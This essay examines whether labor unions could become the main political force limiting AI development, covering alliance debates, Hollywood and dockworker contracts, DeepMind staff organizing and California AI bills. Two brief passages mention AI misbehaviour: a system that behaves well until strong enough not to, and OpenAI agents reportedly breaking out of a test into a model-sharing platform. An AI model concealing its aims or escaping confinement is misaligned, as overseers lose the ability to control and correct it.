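# Could organized labor become the decisive political force for constraining AI development?

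## Why AI safety strategists disagree about an alliance with unions

A labor union is an organization through which workers deal with their employer as a group. Its main tool is collective bargaining, in which the union and one or more employers negotiate a single contract that sets pay and conditions for everyone in the group. If talks fail, the members can strike, meaning they all stop work and the employer loses their output until the two sides settle. Unions also lobby and campaign in elections, often through federations such as the AFL-CIO, which brings together 65 American unions. "Organized labor" refers to both unions and federations.

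The AI safety movement is younger and far smaller than organized labor. Its researchers, advocacy groups and funders are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. They focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some want testing and transparency rules for those systems, and others want governments to stop companies from building stronger ones. For years they worked through technical research and private contact with officials and executives. More recently, part of the movement has sought mass support, and unions are an obvious place to find it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the field's best-known nonprofits, now employs the former union organizer Wes McEnany to build partnerships with labor, according to its page on him.

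Much of the disagreement about such partnerships comes down to what kind of limit on AI people have in mind.

- A *use limit* is a rule on what an employer may do with AI to its own workers or in their work. Since the screenwriters' strike of 2023, for instance, Hollywood studios may not force writers to rewrite AI-generated scripts, as Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* recounts.
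- A *deployment limit* is a rule on where or how an AI product may operate. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, want robotaxis to carry a human safety driver, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).
- A *development limit* is a rule on training or building more powerful systems, up to a pause or a ban. Protesters in San Francisco asked for one in March 2026, when they called on AI companies to commit to a pause if all their rivals paused too.

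Every contract a union signs could limit how the employer uses AI without slowing the training of frontier models. A data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building the facilities that house AI computers, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It stops construction, but it slows AI development only to the extent that companies can't build elsewhere.

To be the decisive force in constraining AI development, organized labor would need leverage over the companies that build frontier AI or over the lawmakers who could bind them. A strike at a film studio, for example, puts no direct pressure on an AI lab. Labor would also need to be united and to include limits on development among its aims. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that leaders at the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention called for significant AI regulation, but some of them rejected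 a data center moratorium. Safety strategists mostly grant that unions have some leverage, but they disagree about whether unions would ever use it to limit AI development.

### The case for an alliance

The case for an alliance starts from the AI safety movement's weakness. According to Understanding AI, the largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco, drew about 200 people. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026. Quiet persuasion has produced results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but they have proved fragile. President Trump rescinded that order, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* pointed out.

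Alex McCoy, head of left coalition at the political advocacy group Humans First, argues that persuasion alone will never outweigh the industry's money and political influence. McCoy thinks AI safety has a chance only if it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together."

The next premise is that other risks move those constituencies more than extinction does. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children mobilized people most and existential risk least. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction himself, but he told Transformer that advocates have to take "side roads to get to the destination." For him, that means seeking out people who worry about their kids or about the data center behind the school.

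The case for an alliance also assumes that campaigns over jobs, surveillance and data centers would reduce the risk of extinction, and this is its weakest premise. McCoy calls these issues "symptoms" of a deeper problem, a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody, and argues that safety advocates have been fighting the same problem from another angle. If that's right, making those executives answerable over jobs would help with extinction too. But control over a company can be very specific. A rule that keeps a chatbot out of a newsroom doesn't stop the chatbot's developer from training the next one. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's patchwork of groups holds together because all of them want to slow and reverse warming. Opponents of AI don't have a common goal like that yet.

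McCoy and Sherman both argue for a broad coalition, without singling out unions. They include unions because unions already have members, staff and experience fighting companies.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go further and make labor the engine of the whole strategy. They start from a paper by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research and that AI accidents could serve as the warning shots that bring one about. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will do the job. Companies can explain away a small accident as a glitch, and after a huge one it may be too late. There may also be no warning at all, if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Their alternative is mass job loss, and the argument goes roughly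 like this:

1. AI will replace workers in many fields faster than they can retrain or find other work, or workers will come to expect this with good reason.
2. The resulting anger is a strong political force, and nobody can dismiss widespread unemployment as a bug.
3. Unions will mobilize, and others who stand to lose will join them, including small-business owners and perhaps employers' organizations.
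4. Labor movements can coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety groups, so they can press many governments at once to sign and enforce a ban.
5. A ban that freezes AI at a level where it can't threaten jobs any further will, incidentally, also keep it from becoming powerful enough to threaten survival.

Sterri and Skjelbred attach demanding conditions. Displacement has to come as a fast shock from outside. If it comes gradually, new jobs appear, governments quiet dissent with small concessions, and workers who lose out blame themselves for not having learned new skills. Automation has to be extensive enough to alarm labor, but not so extensive that society slides into chaos or authoritarian rule. They also admit that mass unemployment could raise the danger, for example by leaving more people who are skilled, desperate and willing to misuse AI.

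Sterri and Skjelbred reason that if workers will act only once automation hurts them, safety advocates might in the short run support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment or a basic income. They call this ethically dubious, though less so than exploiting accidents, because society already permits firms to replace workers with machines. They also think safety advocates would find it hard to lead a workers' revolt against AI if they had done nothing to prevent the automation. The movement would therefore have to split into people who speed up the backlash and people who befriend the unions, and the plan could fail if it became public.

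That is a strange basis for an alliance. Unions exist to win limits on AI use and measures that soften the effects of job loss, and on this theory each such victory makes the ban less likely. A union leader who read the paper would have good reason to refuse to join.

Another objection is that the backlash will come too late, since a lab can build a dangerous model long before the economy absorbs it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that frontier AI needs enormous investment and investors want to see profitable products along the way, so rapid automation should arrive before the models that threaten survival. The events of 2026 don't fit that order very well. That summer, Jordan Schneider, host of the policy podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, remarked in an interview that American unemployment was still low. His guest already had an example of a company losing control over models internally. He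 cited the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into a platform for sharing AI models.

### The case against

That guest was Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank and the most persistent critic of a popular strategy for AI safety. His first treatment of the labor question, *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), surveyed the issue more than it took a position. Leicht predicted that jobs would crowd out everything else in AI policy, because people vote on job losses that affect them or their neighbors, and politicians are practiced at promising to protect work. Any agenda without a link to jobs would lose priority.

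Leicht saw three ways for safety advocates to respond, and didn't choose among them. They could ally with the incumbents, the workers and firms AI threatens, as they did when they sought the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a California safety bill. This suits anyone who wants development to slow down, but it makes it much harder to win support for safety policy from the pro-technology officials around President Trump. They could ally with the disruptors, who share their belief that AI will transform the world, but then a popular backlash against AI might defeat the safety agenda too. Or they could stay out of the fight and offer technical proposals to both sides. In that case costly measures such as a slowdown would have no political sponsor, and a few safety groups that took sides could make all the others look partisan.

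By September, Leicht was arguing in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety is a bad subject for a mass movement. A movement needs fixed demands, but useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. If activists had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. A movement also needs visible progress, and people can't see the risk of extinction fall the way they can count road deaths. Leicht therefore expected neighboring causes with simpler messages to take the movement over. He also thought a movement would undermine existing support. Senators had voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws because the opposition looked genuine, and he doubted it would have carried the same weight if critics could have traced it to safety funders.

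Some of this doesn't apply to unions. AI safety advocates didn't create the Teamsters, so it would be hard to portray the union as their front. Leicht more or less grants this, since the same essay recommends narrow groups that speak for one constituency and gives labor as an example of a suitable theme. But the takeover worry is worse with unions than with a new movement. Union leaders answer to members who elected them to protect jobs and pay, and they have no mandate to prevent extinction. If they could win strong job protections by dropping a limit on AI development, they would have good reason to do so.

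A related worry is that an alliance could damage safety advocates' credibility. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares them to an astronomer who warns of an asteroid but also posts about zoning reform, so people start to treat the asteroid as ordinary politics. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, told Transformer that AI must at all costs avoid the kind of partisan split that formed over climate change in the United States.

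McCoy replies that the AI safety movement can't stay above politics, and he called Leicht's position "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found in AI safety. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later, that the organized groups that take part will shape the result, and that a movement that stays out will find its concerns missing. Transformer adds that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so joining a coalition could hardly lower its priority. This is a good answer to the claim that an alliance would push catastrophic risk off the agenda, but it doesn't show that an alliance would get the issue onto the agenda.

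Leicht's views shifted a little in 2026, mostly by becoming more precise about what public pressure can do. In *Seductive Salience*, he concedes that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers, will never pass without it. Pressure is also good at blocking proposals, as the moratorium fight showed. But he thinks it is bad at producing the exact rules that frontier safety needs. His example is the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Safety advocates had helped bring Sanders to the subject, and Leicht judged the resulting proposal ill-advised and almost certain to fail. He also wrote that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail."

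Leicht made his most important argument in the ChinaTalk interview, after Schneider suggested that 10% unemployment would make a pause achievable. Leicht agreed that it would produce a pause on *deployment*, but he was less sure about development. People who have lost their jobs to AI will be upset that these systems are suddenly everywhere, he argued, so the natural remedy is to limit their use. Labs could then fully satisfy workers' demands while keeping their models in-house and using them to build better ones.

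This directly challenges the fifth step of Sterri and Skjelbred's argument. They see the same danger, writing that a ban on deployment alone would probably not stop research, and that the delay would make the eventual release of much stronger models more dangerous. But they give little reason to think that angry workers would hold out for a ban on research when a ban on deployment would save their jobs. The best available answer is a point they make for another purpose, that investors stop paying for models nobody may sell. If so, a strict enough limit on deployment would also cut off funding for development. It is unclear how strict the limit would have to be and how many countries would have to adopt it. Leicht does accept that a slowdown through data center restrictions could attract a fairly broad populist base.

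### Steering AI instead of stopping it

Some of the most influential writing on labor and technology has a different aim. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the assumption that productivity gains reach workers automatically. They say workers benefit only if new technology makes them more useful, through new tasks or better tools, rather than replacing them, as it too often does, and if they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output grew while wages barely moved. In the decades after 1945, when American unions were strong and bargained over training for new machines, wages rose along with productivity. The European Center for Populism Studies summarizes Acemoglu as insisting that technological progress is "a political choice."

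On this view, unions should use their power to push companies toward AI that lets a nurse do more and away from AI that replaces a clerk at a small saving. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws that make employers disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, along with seats for workers on company boards. An essay in Common Dreams makes a similar case for unions to bargain over how AI enters the workplace, instead of the traditional approach of negotiating severance pay after the jobs are gone. These proposals all limit how AI is used, so a frontier developer could comply with every one of them and still train its next model on schedule. Acemoglu and Johnson would go beyond the workplace and use taxes and subsidies to change what kind of technology companies build. But their goal is shared prosperity, and a system that complements workers well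 might still help someone make a pathogen.

The journalist Brian Merchant approaches the question through the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. His *Blood in the Machine* (2023) disputes their reputation for fearing technology. Many of them worked with machines every day. They broke the frames of owners who used them to cut wages and make shoddy goods, and often left other owners' frames alone. The law barred workers from forming unions, so they could not simply bargain. Parliament sent soldiers against them and made frame-breaking a hanging offense. In Merchant's telling, they wanted a say in how employers used the machinery, which in modern terms is closer to a limit on use than to a ban on invention.

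Both sides of the alliance debate cite the Luddites. Sterri and Skjelbred take them as evidence that displacement makes people angry, and Leicht traces a line from them through the trade unions to Britain's Labour Party. Neither point helps someone who wants to stop a technology, because the Luddites' anger and large political legacy did not get rid of the machines.

Merchant doubts that today's unions agree on an aim for AI. He told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO would probably have no clear answer on what should happen with AI policy. He said many in the labor movement see AI more as the latest round of automation and surveillance than as something new, and that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Some on the left see talk of extinction as industry hype. Both sides are therefore reluctant, but safety advocates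 debating an alliance tend to overlook whether labor would want one.

### The timing problem

A strike works because the employer can't easily get the work done without the strikers. AI progress could change that, and unions would then lose the leverage that makes them attractive as allies.

Small versions of this have already happened. Jeffrey Vogt and Ruwan Subasinghe, two lawyers for international labor organizations, describe them in *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros*. When journalists at *The Guardian* struck in late 2024, management used AI to write headlines. The strikers noticed because the headlines were odd. Weeks earlier, when technology staff at *The New York Times* struck, the head of the AI company Perplexity offered the publisher his firm's services. He later said he meant to provide technical support on a busy day, which was the strikers' job, and not to replace them.

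Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the general argument in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and skilled staff. Once AI can do the work, that need fades and so does everyone's bargaining power. This is a more serious problem for the alliance than AI-written headlines, because it weakens political leverage as well as strikes. A union that can no longer stop production might still deliver votes, but Drago and Laine argue that citizens' power over their rulers also depends on being needed.

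There have been two kinds of reply so far, and one is legal. American law lets employers hire replacements during a strike over pay or conditions, but nobody knows how courts would treat replacing strikers with software. An article on the labor-law site OnLabor proposes that courts presume retaliation when an employer automates strikers' jobs, unless the employer can show specifically how the strike raised its costs and why automation makes more economic sense than it did before. Vogt and Subasinghe look to the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards. Its committee on freedom of association has long treated hiring strikebreakers outside essential services as a serious violation, and they argue that it should treat AI the same way, though it has not yet had a case. Rules like these would protect strikers, but they can't keep an employer dependent on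 workers when a machine does the work as well, and an employer who has stopped hiring doesn't need to break a strike.

The other reply is that the moment hasn't passed. *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), an essay republished in July 2026 by the TUC, Britain's union federation, argues that adoption of AI is weak, that the promised leap in productivity has not arrived, and that workers have leverage for as long as this lasts. The argument is about firms' use of AI, not the models' capabilities, which have been changing much faster. It implies that unions should quickly turn their current leverage into contracts and laws that will outlast it.

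That advice is hard to square with Sterri and Skjelbred's plan, which needs displacement to be far along before labor turns on frontier AI. By then, many of the protesters would have no jobs to strike from, so their movement would have to win through votes and unrest. Strikes are strongest now, when most workers have not lost anything to AI and have little reason to walk out over the training of a frontier model. Workers' power to strike won't decline evenly, either. Leicht expects junior white-collar workers to feel displacement first. Electricians should stay hard to replace for longer, and they could in principle hold up the data centers that frontier AI depends on, but many of them earn a living building those data centers.

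## What strikes, contracts and workplace organizing have won

Hollywood is the clearest test of what a strike can win on AI. Writers and actors struck in 2023, with AI among their grievances, and both unions negotiated again in 2026, when AI models were far better. Other useful cases come from the docks and the 1940s music business, where unions fought earlier kinds of automation. Staff at AI companies have only begun to organize, but only they could withhold the labor that builds frontier AI.

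### Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargains with an alliance of the big studios and streaming companies. About 11,500 writers stopped work from May to September 2023. Studios can shoot the scripts they already have, but eventually they run out, and the strike cramped production schedules, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The contract that ended it had four main terms on AI:

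- AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to take credit away from a writer.
- A studio that hands a writer AI-generated material must disclose this.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

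A studio can still give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but it has to credit the writer as if the draft didn't exist. That removes much of the studio's incentive to produce one.

In 2026 the WGA and the studios settled in under a month without a strike. The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and runs to May 1, 2030. It adds a modest gain on AI training. According to the WGA summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including pay for writers, but can't refuse it. The clause binds only the studios, so it doesn't affect an AI developer that obtains scripts without asking the studios. The union's main concern in the talks was its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions.

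The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023. Its main AI issue was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer. Under the 2023 contract, a studio must get the performer's consent to create and use a replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. If the replica comes from a scan made on the job, the studio generally pays for the days the performer would have worked. Members approved the deal by 78% to 22%, with 38% turnout, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

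Consent and payment rules protect actors whose likenesses are copied, but a synthetic performer is generated from scratch and resembles no particular actor. The 2023 contract gave the union little more than notice and a chance to bargain if a studio planned to use one in place of a human. The issue became urgent in 2025, when an AI-generated "actress" named Tilly Norwood drew publicity. Under the 2026 contract, producers must show that a synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" to a production, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported. Union leaders expect this test, backed by an arbitration clause, to confine synthetic performers to a few edge cases, according to RedShark News. They may be right, but the two sides never defined the phrase, so its meaning will depend on how arbitrators interpret it over the contract's four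 years, as synthetic performers get cheaper and more convincing.

These are all limits on how AI is used. The notice rule on training comes closest to affecting development, because scripts are used to train AI models, but at most it makes one kind of data more expensive.

### The docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In October 2024 it struck for three days against the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the group of shipping lines and port operators that employs its members. The union wanted higher pay and protection from driverless trucks, automated cranes and automated gates, as Fortune (2024) reported.

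The strike ended with a deal to raise wages 62% over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. USMX's *Master Contract* bars employers from developing "fully-automated" terminals or using "fully-automated" container-handling equipment, and defines the term as "devoid of human interaction." It also bars them from using remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which move containers on and off ships. Both bans last until September 30, 2030.

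The contract allows, with conditions, the rail-mounted gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard, which were at the center of the dispute. A month before the deal, the ILA's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, had written that 95% of the work these cranes do is fully automated and that the employers' real purpose was "job elimination," as quoted by Recycling Today. Under the contract, new cranes may run by remote control, but a union member must control the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator per crane. Within the stacks, software may assist the operator.

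For other new technology, the contract requires an employer to notify the union, and the local parties then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, and then the case goes to an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. The union can delay a new machine for about half a year and influence how many people work with it, but can't veto it. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

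The strike probably deserves less credit for all this than it usually gets. The 2018 contract already banned full automation, as Supply Chain Dive reported at the time. President-elect Trump also supported the union during the final talks. The ILA called him a "hero," and according to FreightWaves' *Port employers follow ILA, praise Trump for new union contract, avoiding strike*, the employers praised him too. With a second strike due in six days, it is hard to tell whether that threat or Trump's support moved the employers.

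This is in effect a limit on deployment, though it comes from a private contract and covers one industry on two coasts. Crane makers can keep improving their products and sell fully automated versions elsewhere.

Dockworkers can win terms like these because a region's cargo has to pass through a small number of ports, and waiting ships cost money every day. One union covers all the ports on the coast, so shippers can't avoid a strike by diverting ships to another port there. A strike of only three days caused backlogs at 36 ports and a surge in shipping prices, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

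AI doesn't have an obvious equivalent. A developer can move a training run to a data center in another state or country, and a finished data center needs few people to run it. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, but most are in Taiwan and South Korea, where American unions have no members. That leaves the people who design and train the models, who are scarce and work for a few companies.

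### Two older bargains

The musicians' strike of 1942 is closer to the AI case than the dockworkers' case is, because the strikers made the records that were replacing them. Radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records where live bands used to play. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, could not stop that, but his members could refuse to make new records. On August 1, they stopped recording for the commercial labels.

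The labels coped for a while by releasing recordings they had stockpiled before the deadline and songs by singers with only vocal backing, since most singers weren't in the union. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts.

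The union delayed new recordings for one to two years and then got paid for them. It did not reduce the use of records, and the fund gave it a financial interest in their sales. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which outlawed such payments to a union-controlled fund. The union's second recording ban, in 1948, ended with a similar fund run by an independent trustee.

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union, now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, gave up work rules that had kept crews large and agreed in advance to let employers bring in labor-saving machinery. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers and paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income. People who might have become dockworkers later received nothing and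 had no vote on the agreement.

The agreement removed obstacles to the technology, just as the shipping container was arriving. The current West Coast contract takes the same approach. It permits "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" and bars the union from interfering with labor-saving devices, according to the employers' association PMA. East Coast and West Coast dockworkers do the same work and have similar leverage but made opposite bargains, which suggests that leverage alone does not guarantee restraint. The West Coast union dropped a limit on technology once its members were safe, as Leicht's argument would lead us to expect.

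| Agreement | Effect on the technology | Ends | Kind of limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, 2026 | Credit, disclosure, no forced use; notice and talks when studios license scripts for training | May 2030 | Use |
| Actors, 2026 | Consent and pay for replicas; a value test for synthetic performers | 2030 | Use |
| East and Gulf Coast docks, 2024 | No full automation or remote ship-to-shore cranes; staffed yard cranes allowed | September 2030 | Deployment, in one industry |
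| Musicians, 1943–44 | New recordings delayed, then a royalty per record | 1947 | None (payment) |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Employers free to mechanize | 1966, then renewed | None (payment) |

### What happens in ordinary firms

These famous cases may be unusual. In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017) looked for the average effect of unions on innovation across many American firms. Firms with unions differ from firms without them in many other ways, so the study compared firms where workers narrowly voted for a union with firms where they narrowly voted against one. A workplace with 51% in favor should be much like one with 49%, so any later difference in innovation is probably due to the union.

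Three years after a union election, firms where the union won had 8.7% fewer patents than firms where it lost, and their patents were 12.5% lower in quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The firms had cut research spending, some of their productive inventors had left, and those who stayed or joined produced less. A common explanation is that firms invest less when they expect a union to claim part of the returns. If so, unions slow innovation even when they don't try to.

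The narrow winners and losers this design compares may not be so alike. Brigham Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found signs of manipulation in close votes, favoring employers when Republicans controlled the federal labor board and unions otherwise. The design's estimates also cover patents of every kind, mostly from long before modern AI.

Even if the estimate is correct, an effect of this size is small compared with the pace of frontier AI. Bradley, Kim and Tian also found that firms moved innovation away from the states where unions had won, so some of the work continued elsewhere. An AI company could move its research too, and researchers who left a unionized lab would probably go to a rival.

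### Staff at AI companies

Tech workers without a union have twice forced a major AI company to change course. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board took him back within days.

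The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of workers' leverage, but it should worry anyone who hopes that staff will restrain AI. Employees defeated a board whose legal duty was to the company's mission rather than its investors. Many also owned equity and stood to lose a planned share sale that would have let them cash some of it in. Unlike dockworkers who opposed cranes, workers who own part of a lab lose money if it slows down.

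The most advanced attempt to unionize is at Google DeepMind's London office. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose," and more than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. In May, DeepMind staff asked Google to recognize two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, called it a bid for the first union at a frontier AI lab. The widely quoted 98% vote in favor was held only among DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU.

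The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, and to restore its pledge, dropped in February 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes," in which staff stop working on core products such as Gemini.

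Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an account sympathetic to the union, reported that by December 1 the staff expected a ballot of about 1,200 people soon. A new British law has also helped organizers by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. Under it, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

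Winning the ballot may not get the staff what they want. Management argues that staff can bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and it is largely right about what the law compels. Those are the subjects forced recognition covers in Britain, and the only ones listed in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. Google could agree to discuss military contracts, but the law doesn't require it to. British law protects strikes over the terms of people's work, and a walkout against a company's choice of customers might not qualify. A demand for the right to refuse a project is easier to defend, since it concerns what an employee has to do. American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but it generally leaves decisions about what to make to management, and a union may not strike to force a deal on those decisions.

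The bid has not yet produced a contract. The clearest concession came after one employee, the research engineer and union supporter Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over DeepMind's military work and published her employment terms, including a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses for existing staff. That change would matter for safety whatever happens to the union, because employees may be the first to see a dangerous model.

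Accounts differ on how replaceable these workers are. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had eroded their leverage since 2018. In July 2026, more than 4,500 Google workers demanded protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), which suggests they don't feel indispensable. DeepMind's researchers seem to have more leverage. Staff told Steinhorn that the office has had no layoffs in years and that management worries about people leaving. They also want a union in place before companies can claim that AI does research as well as they do. High pay and stock make organizing harder at DeepMind, as they do across the industry. Only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

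A strike at one AI lab would mostly delay that lab's next model, while competitors carried on. Liguori argues that AI companies can't withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance. That may be true over months, but a trained model keeps running when its researchers stop work. To slow frontier AI development as a whole, staff at several labs in at least two countries would have to strike together, much as the ILA closes every port on its coast at once. No existing organization could call such a strike.

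The DeepMind staff haven't asked for anything like that. Their weapons pledge would mainly limit deployment, and the right to refuse projects would protect individuals without stopping the projects. An independent ethics body might come closer to limiting development if it could block a model's training, but the campaign for it grew out of concern about military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted Liguori's reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse." One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States care more about existential risk than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union there. The same person had heard that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to organizing, partly out of concern about corporate governance that concentrates power. This is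 secondhand, but a union formed for those reasons would be the first with a motive to bargain over development itself.

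## What unions have done about AI laws

Unlike a union contract, a law can bind an AI developer that has never dealt with a union. American unions have lobbied hardest for rules on AI in workplaces and vehicles, but since 2024 a few have also backed limits on the models themselves.

### SB 1047 and its successor

California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes and had almost nothing to do with jobs, so it is a fair test of what unions will do for AI safety when their members have no special stake. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies could still have trained models of any size, so the bill would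 have limited development only mildly.

The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024, after both houses had passed the bill, and urged him to sign it, mainly on public safety grounds. The service workers' union SEIU also supported the bill, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a separate letter describing a danger to everyone, not just artists. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and could give the public false confidence about smaller ones.

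Twelve days earlier, Newsom had gone to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills the union had sponsored. One voids vague contract terms that would let a company use a performer's digital replica in place of the performer. The other requires consent from a dead performer's estate before a replica is used. So in the same month, Newsom gave the union two limits on how AI is used and vetoed the limit it wanted on how AI is developed. The studios had already accepted similar terms on replicas in the 2023 contract, while some of the state's richest companies were fighting SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA also had little reason to punish Newsom for the veto when he had just signed the bills it cared about most.

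The episode shows that a union will endorse a catastrophic-risk law with no provisions for its members, but not that the endorsement had much effect.

Newsom signed a weaker successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Unions did not sponsor the bill, and much of its design came from an expert panel Newsom set up after the veto, so it is hard to credit them with California's one AI safety law. The California Labor Federation was working on its own bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act," which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire people. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53.

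### The preemption fights

Preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules, has brought unions and safety groups closer together than any other issue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed it. Congress was passing no worker protections, so unions had a chance of winning them only in state legislatures.

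Other opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Safety groups wanted states to be able to pass laws like SB 53. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington, and 40 attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium. Parents' groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children and about Nashville's musicians, whose voices her state had just protected from AI imitation. She negotiated a five-year compromise, then abandoned it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

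A margin like that is weak evidence of who was decisive, because almost nobody wanted to be seen defending the industry once the compromise had collapsed. The votes in doubt had been those of Republicans, who had more reason to listen to their governors and to parents than to the AFL-CIO. Labor was useful to the coalition, but the coalition might well have won without it.

The industry kept pressing Congress to block state AI laws. Congress declined again in December 2025, and President Trump then signed an executive order meant to deter states from regulating. Labor's fullest reply was a letter to Congress in the spring of 2026, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter called for federal legislation that would be "a floor, not a ceiling." Its signers included the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of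 Teachers (AFT), SEIU, the Communications Workers of America and the Writers Guild of America West. Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, also signed, and a third, the Future of Life Institute, added its name after the letter was sent.

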